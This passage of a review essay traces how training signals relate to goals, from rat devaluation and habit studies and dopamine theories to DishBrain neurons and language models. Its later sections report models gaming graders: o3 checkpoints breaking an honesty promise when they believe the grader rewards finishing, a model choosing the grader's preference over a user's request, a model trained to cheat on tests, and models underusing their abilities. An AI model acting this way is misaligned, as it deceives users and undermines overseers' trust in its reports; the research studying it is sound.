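Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal have plenty of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. They had 45 minutes to drink that flavour before one test and a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one. They had drunk about the same amount both times, so being full can't explain the difference.

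An animal may also have to learn what a food is worth to it. Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food when they were hungry and tested them when they were not. They pressed less only if he had let them eat the food while they weren't hungry. In Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model, a meal becomes less rewarding as soon as hunger falls. But these rats seem to have acted on an old estimate of the food's value until they had tried it in their new state.

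Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before and changes what pressing achieves. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of this, which for a rat at a lever is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press})$$

Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.05 in each second that it presses and never gets one otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free pellets with probability 0.05 in each second without a press, ΔP falls to 0. Pressing still produces pellets as often as before, but the rat would get just as many by doing nothing.

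*Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* (2026) used a simpler version with mice. Pressing the lever stopped producing food, which instead came at random, about every 80 seconds. After eight days the mice pressed significantly less but went to the food tray as often as on the first day, so they still wanted the food. However, a mouse with no belief about the lever would probably also press less once food stopped following its presses. The design in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* avoids this problem. Rats had two levers that produced different foods. For ten days the experimenters weakened the link between one lever and its food, while both levers still produced their own foods. If a rat slows down only on the lever with the weakened link, the reason can't be a lack of reward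 or general tiredness.

Brain damage can impair an animal's ability to track which actions earn food without impairing its ability to learn those actions. According to *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex learn to press a lever at a normal rate, but their pressing is insensitive to contingency degradation.

An action that passes both tests meets Heyes and Dickinson's demand in a modest sense. "Belief" here means only that the animal stores and uses information about what its action produces, which doesn't require being conscious of that information. This is still much more than correcting for disturbances, which even a bacterium swimming up a chemical gradient does to some extent.

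Devaluation also helps with Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle, in which a mouse that wants cheese and a bad planner that hates it behave identically in every maze. If nausea makes a food less attractive, the mouse should work less for it afterwards, while a planner that always seeks what it hates should work harder. We could still explain a rat that works less as a bad planner by supposing that nausea makes it like the food more, but we'd have no other reason to suppose that.

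### Habits

In the devaluation test, rats with moderate training press a lever less for a food they no longer want, but rats with extensive training keep pressing. Psychologists call this a habit and explain it by a direct link between a situation and a response, which grows stronger each time a reward follows the response.

Habits are the critical test of defining an animal's goals by the reward that trained it. A rat trained with food to press a lever can keep pressing out of habit when it doesn't want the food. We could say that it now maximises a reward for pressing, but we would again be choosing the reward to fit the behaviour. The habit may still have a narrower purpose. If the rat walks to the lever from any corner of the box and pushes it down, it seems to be trying to get the lever down, though no longer to get the food.

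Failing the devaluation test is weak evidence of habit on its own, because an animal could fail for other reasons, such as forgetting which food the lever produces. To find positive evidence, Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained rats to make one response to one signal and another response to a second signal, with the same food for both. Devaluing the food did not reduce their responding, but they still made the right response to each signal. Because the food was the same, thinking of it could not have helped them choose, so the signals themselves probably controlled their responses.

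Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that practice has the same effect on people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for M&Ms or corn chips and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. The snack's loss of appeal affected key pressing less in those who had trained for three days than in those who had trained for one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to produce habits by longer training, made between 2011 and 2016 with 304 participants in all. The last two attempts followed Tricomi's procedure closely.

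| Task | Participants | Amounts of training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earphone |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Announcing that some coins now cost points |
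| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal |

People clearly took the change in value into account. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. In the noise experiment, the corresponding changes were a 79% cut and a 1% rise. But longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to the change in any of the five experiments. The noise experiment came closest to showing this effect (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training did not differ from those with the least. In each of the last three experiments, the data favoured a model without an effect of training by about four to one.

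These participants also pursued their goal better than chance, but imperfectly. In an extra test in Amsterdam, people had to respond quickly, and only for the snack they still wanted. They had 27 chances to press for each snack, and on average pressed 22.5 times for the one they wanted and 2.6 times for the other. Someone responding at random would have pressed equally often for both, and someone responding perfectly would have pressed 27 times for the wanted snack and never for the other.

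De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people have no habits. Participants kept making some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments, although practice didn't change how many. Healthy people may form habits but override them when they are paying attention. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made habits harder to override. Rats that can choose between two responses during training also stay goal-directed after extensive practice, and three of the five experiments offered such a choice. The training may also have been too short, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. A field experiment found evidence of habits in everyday life. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the habit didn't predict how much they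 ate in a meeting room.

Later results are mixed. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people trained with a game on their phones, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who got the most training and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues used a version of the test in which responding prevents the reward, and it didn't detect habits.

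Devaluation tests are also hard to interpret in patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder perform worse on them than healthy people, but a person who keeps responding for an unwanted outcome may have either an unusually strong habit or unusually weak control over an ordinary habit. The test measures only the balance between habit and control. De Wit and colleagues think weak control better explains this disorder, partly because patients who failed the test also knew less about which response produced which outcome.

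There is strong evidence that reward can train behaviour in rats that persists when it no longer leads to an outcome they want. The evidence that repetition alone produces such behaviour in people is much weaker.

### Giving up food and taking extra trouble

An animal acting from habit can waste effort because it doesn't take account of the outcome. In other experiments, animals and people seem to give up reward on purpose. Gershman describes a 1974 experiment by Kendall in which pigeons chose between two options. One always gave food after a white light. The other gave food half the time, and showed a green light if food was coming and a red light if it wasn't. The pigeons preferred the second option, although it gave them half as much food. When the coloured lights no longer predicted the food, the pigeons strongly preferred the first option.

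This preference is not random, because it reversed when the lights became uninformative. It is also clearly not the best way to get food. The pigeons could not use the information, since nothing they did after the light affected whether food came.

One explanation is that pigeons value information for its own sake. From the green or red light, the pigeon learns which of two equally likely outcomes will follow, a gain of ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information. In the model that Konaka and Naoki fitted to their rat, an option's score is its expected food plus c times its expected information. If a pigeon scores options this way, the informative option scores 0.5 + 0.69c and the certain one scores 1. The pigeon will choose the informative option if c is above 0.72, and will switch to the certain one if the lights stop being informative. This fits both of Kendall's results, though Konaka and Naoki's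 rat had a negative c, meaning that information lowered an option's score. People sometimes avoid information too. Those at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test.

Gershman tries to explain the behavior of both the pigeons and the people by expected reward prediction error. Someone whose estimate is too optimistic should avoid learning the truth, because on average it will be a disappointment, whereas for someone whose estimate is too pessimistic it will on average be a pleasant surprise. He suggests that pigeons underestimate the value of food when it comes long after the light, because the delay makes the amount harder to judge. Later experiments partly support this, since pigeons choose the poorer option mainly when the delay is long.

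But pessimism may not favour the poorer option. Suppose a pigeon underestimates every option's value by a fifth. It will value the certain option at 0.8 instead of 1 and the informative one at 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the expected prediction error is 0.2 for the certain option and 0.1 for the informative one. Gershman's rule would then pick the certain option. The explanation works only if pigeons underrate the informative option by more than the certain one, and we would need to measure their estimates to find out.

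Children take unnecessary trouble when they play. Chu and Schulz (2023) brought four- and five-year-olds into a room with pencils attached to the wall. The children could reach some pencils easily but had to jump for others. Most children asked to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but those asked to play a game to get one tended to jump. In a similar experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. All the children asked to get the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those asked to play followed the spiral.

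Some children fetched the pencil efficiently, so children of this age can see which way is easier. Jumping is an inefficient way to get a pencil, so the children who were playing probably had a different goal, to play a jumping game, and pursued it sensibly. Gershman suggests that they choose goals whose results are less predictable and teach them about their own abilities. The experiments are consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that jumping is fun. We could distinguish these explanations by letting children play the same game until they could predict exactly how well they would do. If expected prediction error attracts them, they should then lose interest.

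Adults also give up reward when they choose between series of payments. They usually prefer payments that rise over time, even if the total is lower. A learner that discounts later rewards should prefer falling payments if the total is the same. An agent that seeks positive prediction errors would prefer rising payments, because each payment is larger than the last. Again, there are other explanations, such as a dislike of pay cuts.

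### Whether animals pursue the dopamine signal

If animals sought prediction errors, the signal from dopamine neurons would be an obvious candidate for what they seek. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a monkey that learned to reach for a lever when a light came on, for a drop of juice. Over several days of training, the burst of firing in its dopamine neurons moved from the juice to the light. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing dropped when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light, even though nothing in between marked the time.

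The formula for reward prediction error reproduces this pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and comes two steps after the light, with a discount factor of 0.9. Once the monkey has learned this, the value is 0.81 when the light comes on and 0.9 one step later. If the monkey expects almost nothing before the light, the light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. The error is then zero if the juice arrives and −0.9 if it doesn't.

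Schultz and colleagues proposed that the signal both adjusts connections in the brain to improve predictions and influences which action the animal chooses. They also mention rats that press a bar to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, often choosing this over food and sex. Pathways associated with dopamine are among the best sites for the electrode. The rats may be pursuing the signal, but they would behave the same way if it only strengthened whatever they had just done, just as training with food can make a rat press a lever for pellets it doesn't want. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) cites many experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons after an action made animals repeat it. These experiments are good evidence that the signal causes learning, but they don't show whether the animals want the signal.

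Watching animals work for ordinary rewards doesn't help much in telling whether they pursue the reward or the prediction error. Expected prediction error is the true value minus the animal's present estimate, so as long as that estimate stayed fixed, a monkey working for the dopamine signal would choose the same actions as one working for juice.

Dopamine also seems to affect behaviour in the moment, without acting as a teaching signal or a goal. According to *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, depleting an animal's dopamine impairs its performance of a task more than its learning. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026), experimenters weakened the link between a smell and water. The mice's anticipatory licking then followed their dopamine response to the smell rather than the value that a standard learning model assigned to the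 smell.

### Predicting rewards or looking back for their causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the idea that dopamine signals reward prediction errors, at least in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the brain where evidence for it had been strongest. They propose that when something important happens, dopamine marks it as an event whose cause is worth learning, and the animal looks back to see what came before it. The probability that a cue came before a reward can differ from the probability that the reward follows the cue. Suppose a bell rings ten times and is always followed by food, but food also comes ten times without the bell. The probability of food given the bell is 1, while the probability that the bell came before a given delivery of food is only 0.5.

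Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice for which the two accounts make different predictions. Five of them show the pattern:

| What happened to the mice | Expected if dopamine is a reward prediction error | What Jeong and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Drops of sugar water came at random, for the first time in their lives | The response to each drop shrinks slightly | The response grew |
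| The delay between a sound and sugar water rose from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the sound shrinks | No significant change |
| Sugar water stopped following the sound | The response to the sound disappears as the mice stop licking | The response outlasted the licking |
| A second cue came while they waited for the first cue's reward | Dopamine falls below its usual level | A smaller but positive response |
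| Experimenters suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward | The mice learn nothing | Every mouse learned |

All these predictions depend on how a prediction-error model assumes the mouse divides time into situations, such as "two seconds after the sound" or "between trials". Jeong and colleagues accept that they could not rule out every possible division, but object that a theory this flexible can't be refuted.

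*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) defends the older account with a contingency degradation experiment. Mice learned that water followed smell A 75% of the time. The experimenters then doubled the total amount of water for two groups. One group got the extra water without any signal, and the other always got it after a new smell, C. In both groups half of all the water now followed smell A, so the backward probability was the same. But only the mice that got unsignalled water licked less in response to A. Their dopamine response to A also fell sharply, while the other group's fell less.

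A prediction-error model can explain this, because the response to A depends on how much better A is than what the mouse expected just before it. Unsignalled water makes the time between smells more valuable, so A is less of an improvement. If the extra water comes only after C, the time between smells is worth less, so A is a larger improvement. The explanation works only with suitable assumptions about how mice represent the waiting time. A model with perfect timing wrongly predicted that the response would fall equally in both groups. Jeong and colleagues criticised this freedom to choose assumptions, but Qian and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the water, and the networks developed a suitable representation without having it built in.

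*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the mice may have treated smells A and C as similar because both came before water. Every drop of water in the second group would then still have had a familiar kind of cause, which would have protected the link with A. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) adds that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. The total training time they needed stayed the same even when the number of rewards in that time varied twentyfold. This follows naturally from the idea that animals learn by looking back for the causes of rewards, and a standard prediction-error model doesn't explain it.

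Evidence also links dopamine to more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats followed errors in predicting neutral cues before any of the cues had been paired with a reward.

So it is uncertain exactly what dopamine signals in the nucleus accumbens. It may signal a reward prediction error, which corrects the animal's estimates, or it may start a search for causes, as in the model of Jeong and colleagues. The implication for goals is the same on both accounts, because the animal does not have to want the signal to learn from it.

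### A signal that teaches repetition

The clearest case of a signal that drives learning without attracting the animal comes from the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for water depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in this region rose when a mouse turned away from the side of the brain being recorded, and hardly responded to the water.

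Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly the brain predicted that action in that situation. If the brain gives a left turn a probability of 0.5 after a high tone, a left turn produces an error of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction rises to 0.6, and the next left turn produces an error of 0.4. This calculation includes neither reward nor what the mouse senses, so the error differs from both reward prediction error and sensory prediction error.

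The recordings fit this well. The dopamine response shrank as the mice learned the task, and was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound the time before. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, even though the movement was familiar. Giving a larger or smaller drop of water than usual did not significantly change the response.

To find out what the signal does, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice paired with stimulation. The stimulation did not affect the choice during which it occurred, so it worked through learning. Mice that could move freely between a place with stimulation and a place without it neither sought nor avoided the stimulation. When they could choose freely between two ports, they showed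 no preference for one paired with stimulation of this region, but came to prefer one paired with dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens.

An animal with only this signal would learn nothing useful. If it started by choosing left and right equally often, it would strengthen both choices equally and keep choosing at random. In simulations, an agent that learned only from action prediction errors failed the task, an agent that learned only from reward prediction errors succeeded, and an agent with both learned fastest. Reward first makes the correct choice more common, and repetition then stores it. Mice seem to learn in the same order. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

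A link that grows through repetition could explain habits, because it contains no information about the outcome and so would not weaken if the outcome became disgusting. Greenstreet and colleagues base this part of their argument on computer models, and a devaluation test could check it directly. If they are right, mice that rely on the tail of the striatum should keep turning towards the water port even when they no longer want the water.

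## Cultured neurons and AI agents: the training signal compared with the goal pursued

Neuroscientists have to infer the brain's teaching signals from recordings, which is partly why they disagree about what dopamine signals. Engineers choose the training signal for each system they build, so they can compare it directly with what the system does afterwards.

### Neurons that learned to play Pong

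*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which living neurons control the paddle in the computer game Pong. The researchers grew a layer of cortical neurons, from either mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes stimulated a "sensory" area, and the place and rate of the pulses depended on where the ball was. Activity in one "motor" area moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

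When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst of 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and the ball set off again in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this design on the free energy theory. If neurons act to avoid surprise, they should learn to hit the ball, because hits keep their input predictable.

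Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Both kinds of neurons improved, but none of the controls did:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies in the last 15 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| A chip with liquid but no cells | 80 | No |
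| Random noise from a computer | 38 | No |

The t statistics were 6.15 for the mouse neurons and 10.44 for the human ones. Dividing these by the square root of the number of sessions gives average improvements of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which are fairly large. The play was still poor, since Kagan and colleagues count any rally of more than three hits as long. The p-values (below one in ten million) probably overstate the evidence, because the sessions came from only 9 mouse and 11 human cultures, and sessions with the same culture aren't independent.

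The human neurons started out worse than the empty chip and the random noise, so part of their improvement was catching up. By the end, they had longer rallies than every control. More movement doesn't explain this, since the random noise moved the paddle most and this didn't improve its results. However, the cultures seemed to learn the game again in every session.

### Rival explanations of the learning

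In a second experiment of 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback. Some cultures received the original feedback. For others, an equal period of silence replaced the stimulation before the ball restarted in a random direction. The rest received no feedback, and a missed ball bounced back and stayed in play. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved over time, although those with silence did better in the last 15 minutes than those with no feedback. Information about the ball is therefore not enough for learning, because the culture's actions also have to change what happens to the culture.

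It is less clear that predictability causes the learning, because the burst after a hit and the stimulation after a miss also differed in rate and length (100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, compared with 5 a second for four seconds). A useful control would be to deliver regular pulses after a miss, at the same rate and for the same four seconds. If cultures learned just as well from those, unpredictability could not explain the learning.

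Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest a mechanism that involves no predictions. Rapid firing tends to strengthen the connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit may stabilise the wiring that produced the hit, while irregular pulses after a miss disrupt the wiring that produced the miss. The burst would then act much like a reward in ordinary reinforcement. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, reject explanations by reward because nobody knows what a culture finds rewarding. This seems premature, because if the burst makes the activity before it more likely to recur, it works as a reward in the learning rule, whether or not the culture finds anything rewarding.

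One measurement counts against the simplest version of the free energy explanation. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for average surprise. They predicted that it would be lower during play and rise after unpredictable stimulation, and it did both. But it rose even higher after silence, which did not make the cultures improve over time, so the cultures can't just have been learning to avoid whatever raised this entropy. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive of the theory but not conclusive.

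It is also unclear what the goal was. "Hitting the ball" describes what people see on a screen, whereas the neurons only received pulses. If the experimenters swapped the feedback, so that irregular stimulation followed hits, a culture that had been avoiding irregular stimulation should learn to miss. The ball would then be like the lamp above the cheese. Whether the goal was to hit the ball or to avoid irregular stimulation, the cultures seem goal-directed in the minimal sense, since the ball set off in random directions and the paddle met it more often than before.

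### Sentient and intentional behaviour

In the letter *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty neuroscientists objected to the claim that a layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. Much of the dispute is about the word "sentience", which the DishBrain paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) explain in *Playing Brains* that sentience in this minimal sense differs from consciousness. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) reply in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they meant the term to be deflationary, and they propose that future papers include glossaries.

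In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the experiment robust but described the neurons' behavior as simple circuit responses. Her description is compatible with the minimal definition, under which a simple circuit could be sentient. But most readers take "sentient" to mean "able to feel", and the experiment didn't test whether the neurons could feel.

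Friston and colleagues later tried to make the terms more precise:

| Behaviour | How the system chooses what to do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It responds to its present input without anticipating consequences | A thermostat |
| Sentient | It predicts what it will sense after each action | Perhaps an insect |
| Intentional | It works backwards from an end state that it intends to reach | Perhaps a mammal |

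A simulated Pong player started without knowing it could move the paddle. Random input followed every miss, so the player learned that misses make its observations unpredictable and began to avoid missing. After about a minute of simulated time, it managed rallies of up to seven hits in a box 5 units wide and 6 high. In a box 8 wide and 4 high, where the paddle has to start moving earlier, no rally was longer than four hits.

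Friston and colleagues then gave the player an intended state, hitting the ball. The player worked backward from a hit, step by step, to find the situations that could lead to one, and it avoided moves that made no progress. With this change, it played fluently in the harder box after three minutes. Real cultures never played like that, so Friston and colleagues suggest that the cultures' behaviour was sentient but not intentional.

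The simulation shows that avoiding unpredictable input is enough to produce short rallies. It doesn't show that the neurons were doing this, because programs that learn from reward can also play Pong. Clumsy play doesn't show that the cultures lacked an intention either, since they might have had too little information about the ball to play well. The definition of "intentional" is also narrower than goal-directedness. A baby who redirects its reach when someone moves the toy is surely trying to get the toy, but Friston and colleagues say that a baby could not act intentionally by their definition, because it lacks a precise model of the hidden states of the world.

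*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, published in 2025, compares the learning efficiency of mouse and human DishBrain cultures with that of deep reinforcement learning, in which artificial neural networks learn from reward. This kind of comparison can show which system learns more from the same amount of play, but not whether a culture is pursuing hits, avoiding noise or just keeping the connections that the bursts strengthen, because any of these could produce fast or slow learning.

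### How language models separate the signal from the goal

Engineers train language models on both of the quantities that theorists have proposed as goals, first prediction error and then reward.

In the first stage, the model predicts each next word or part of a word in a huge amount of text. Its training signal is surprise in the technical sense, so training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next words more probable.

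Although this training minimises prediction error, it doesn't give the model the goal of making text predictable. During training, the text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model can reduce its errors only by predicting better. A writer whose goal was to minimise surprise could repeat one word forever, just as an agent with that goal could stay in a dark room. A model that has learned to predict human writing will instead tend to produce varied text that resembles it.

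In the later stage, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and a grader scores the results. The grader may be another model, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. The learning algorithm uses the scores as rewards to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When people use the model after training, usually nobody is scoring it and its parameters stay fixed.

The essay *two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric used in learning from the target states that an agent steers towards. The two are easy to confuse because people learn and act at the same time. Only the second kind of goal applies to a model that has stopped learning.

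### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the expectation, held by many researchers, that reinforcement learning will produce agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. In his example, a person enjoys a pizza with friends. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It doesn't create the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry", and it strengthens that thought only if the person was already having it.

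We can see how this works in a simple learning rule of the kind Turner discusses. After an action a in situation s, the rule changes each parameter w by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\, r\, \frac{\partial \ln \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial w}$$

where α is the learning rate, r is the reward and π is the policy. As in Murphy's scheme, the reward changes the policy but isn't an input to it.

Now take the mouse whose trainer always puts the cheese under a lamp. Let c be +1 if the cheese is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let l record the position of the lamp in the same way. Suppose the mouse goes left with probability

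$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c c + w_l l)}}$$

As long as the lamp and the cheese are together, c and l are equal, so every update changes both weights by the same amount. Suppose the mouse already liked lamps, with w_l = 2 and w_c = 0, and training adds 1 to each. The mouse now goes to the cheese 98% of the time. But if the trainer puts the lamp and the cheese at opposite ends, the mouse goes to the lamp with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88, because its goal is mostly the lamp even though the reward was for cheese. Similarly, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead.

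Turner also argues that selecting agents for high reward selects them for whatever goes along with reward, such as putting rubbish in the bin. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but the animals mostly want food, sex and company. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold for an agent that can't safely try everything. An algorithm that did guarantee this for people would force a person to cross the world for cocaine if cocaine gave the most reward.

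These arguments show that reward need not become the agent's goal, but it still could, and two features of language models make this more likely. First, whenever the grader makes a mistake, it rewards something other than the intended task. If a grader misjudges 5 tasks in 100, a model that does what the user wants will be rewarded on 95 of them, while a model that works out what the grader will reward can be rewarded on all 100, so training favours the second model. Second, a language model has already read about graders and rewards before anyone rewards it, so training can strengthen thoughts about the grader that the model is already able to have. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of starting from a pretrained language model.

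### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to help the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate these aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In the texts for one copy, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. The texts for the other copy swap these preferences. If both copies then write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is seeking the grader's approval. The lever experiments with rats use similar logic.

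The documents have to give the two parties opposing preferences, because when Højmark and colleagues changed only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. They tested the improved method on copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. This also shows that training can produce a model that favors users' preferences over a grader's.

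They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always had the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
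|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on its belief about the grader's preference. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests similarly increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

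This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader, and it refutes any general claim that trained models ignore the source of their reward. But it doesn't quite show that they are reward optimisers in Turner's sense. In the promise task, the model got the grader's approval by finishing the work, so it never had to choose between reward and the task. In an example closer to Turner's sense, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that a grader was rewarding even ones and gave an even one. Højmark and colleagues say they hand-picked that example, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

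The test also can't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A student who writes short answers to please an examiner may want the marks only to get into medical school. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking. They also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and a model that considers graders when writing code may not do so in ordinary conversation. A model's output isn't a reliable guide to whether it is considering graders. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

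### How much of its ability a model uses

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

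A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose two mice both reach the cheese 80% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.6. One has a poor sense of smell and can do no better, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. The other can always smell where the cheese is, so it scores only 0.6/1 = 0.6. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, gives both mice the same score unless the causal model includes what they smell.

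In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on tasks with simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. With five blocks to choose from, the two tallest add up to 17.5 cm on average, compared with 15 cm for two random ones. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

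To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues asked it to estimate the height of one block in a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the main task. If the simulated towers average 17 cm and the real ones average 16.6 cm, they exceed a 15 cm baseline by 2 cm and 1.6 cm, so the model's score is 1.6/2 = 0.8.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Three of its five measurements were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They scored very high on a task that required planning and building two towers, although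 no model did the task perfectly.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below its abilities. These results are good evidence that behaviour can serve a goal without being random or the best the agent can manage.

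These results don't show why the models stopped measuring. Their developers may have trained them to keep answers short, in which case the models were balancing the tower against another goal, much as a hungry animal saves energy while it looks for food. The method also assumes that a model tries its hardest when measuring is its only task. If it made equally little effort in both settings, the method would count that low effort as a lack of ability. Researchers could check for this by keeping the task the same and changing only its stated purpose, which shouldn't affect the model's ability.

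### The useless key

A model can also make full use of its abilities while pursuing the wrong goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square in a grid. The model could see the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time in 7-by-7 grids, 79% in 15-by-15 grids and 67% in the grids with the most walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on a habit such as always going right.

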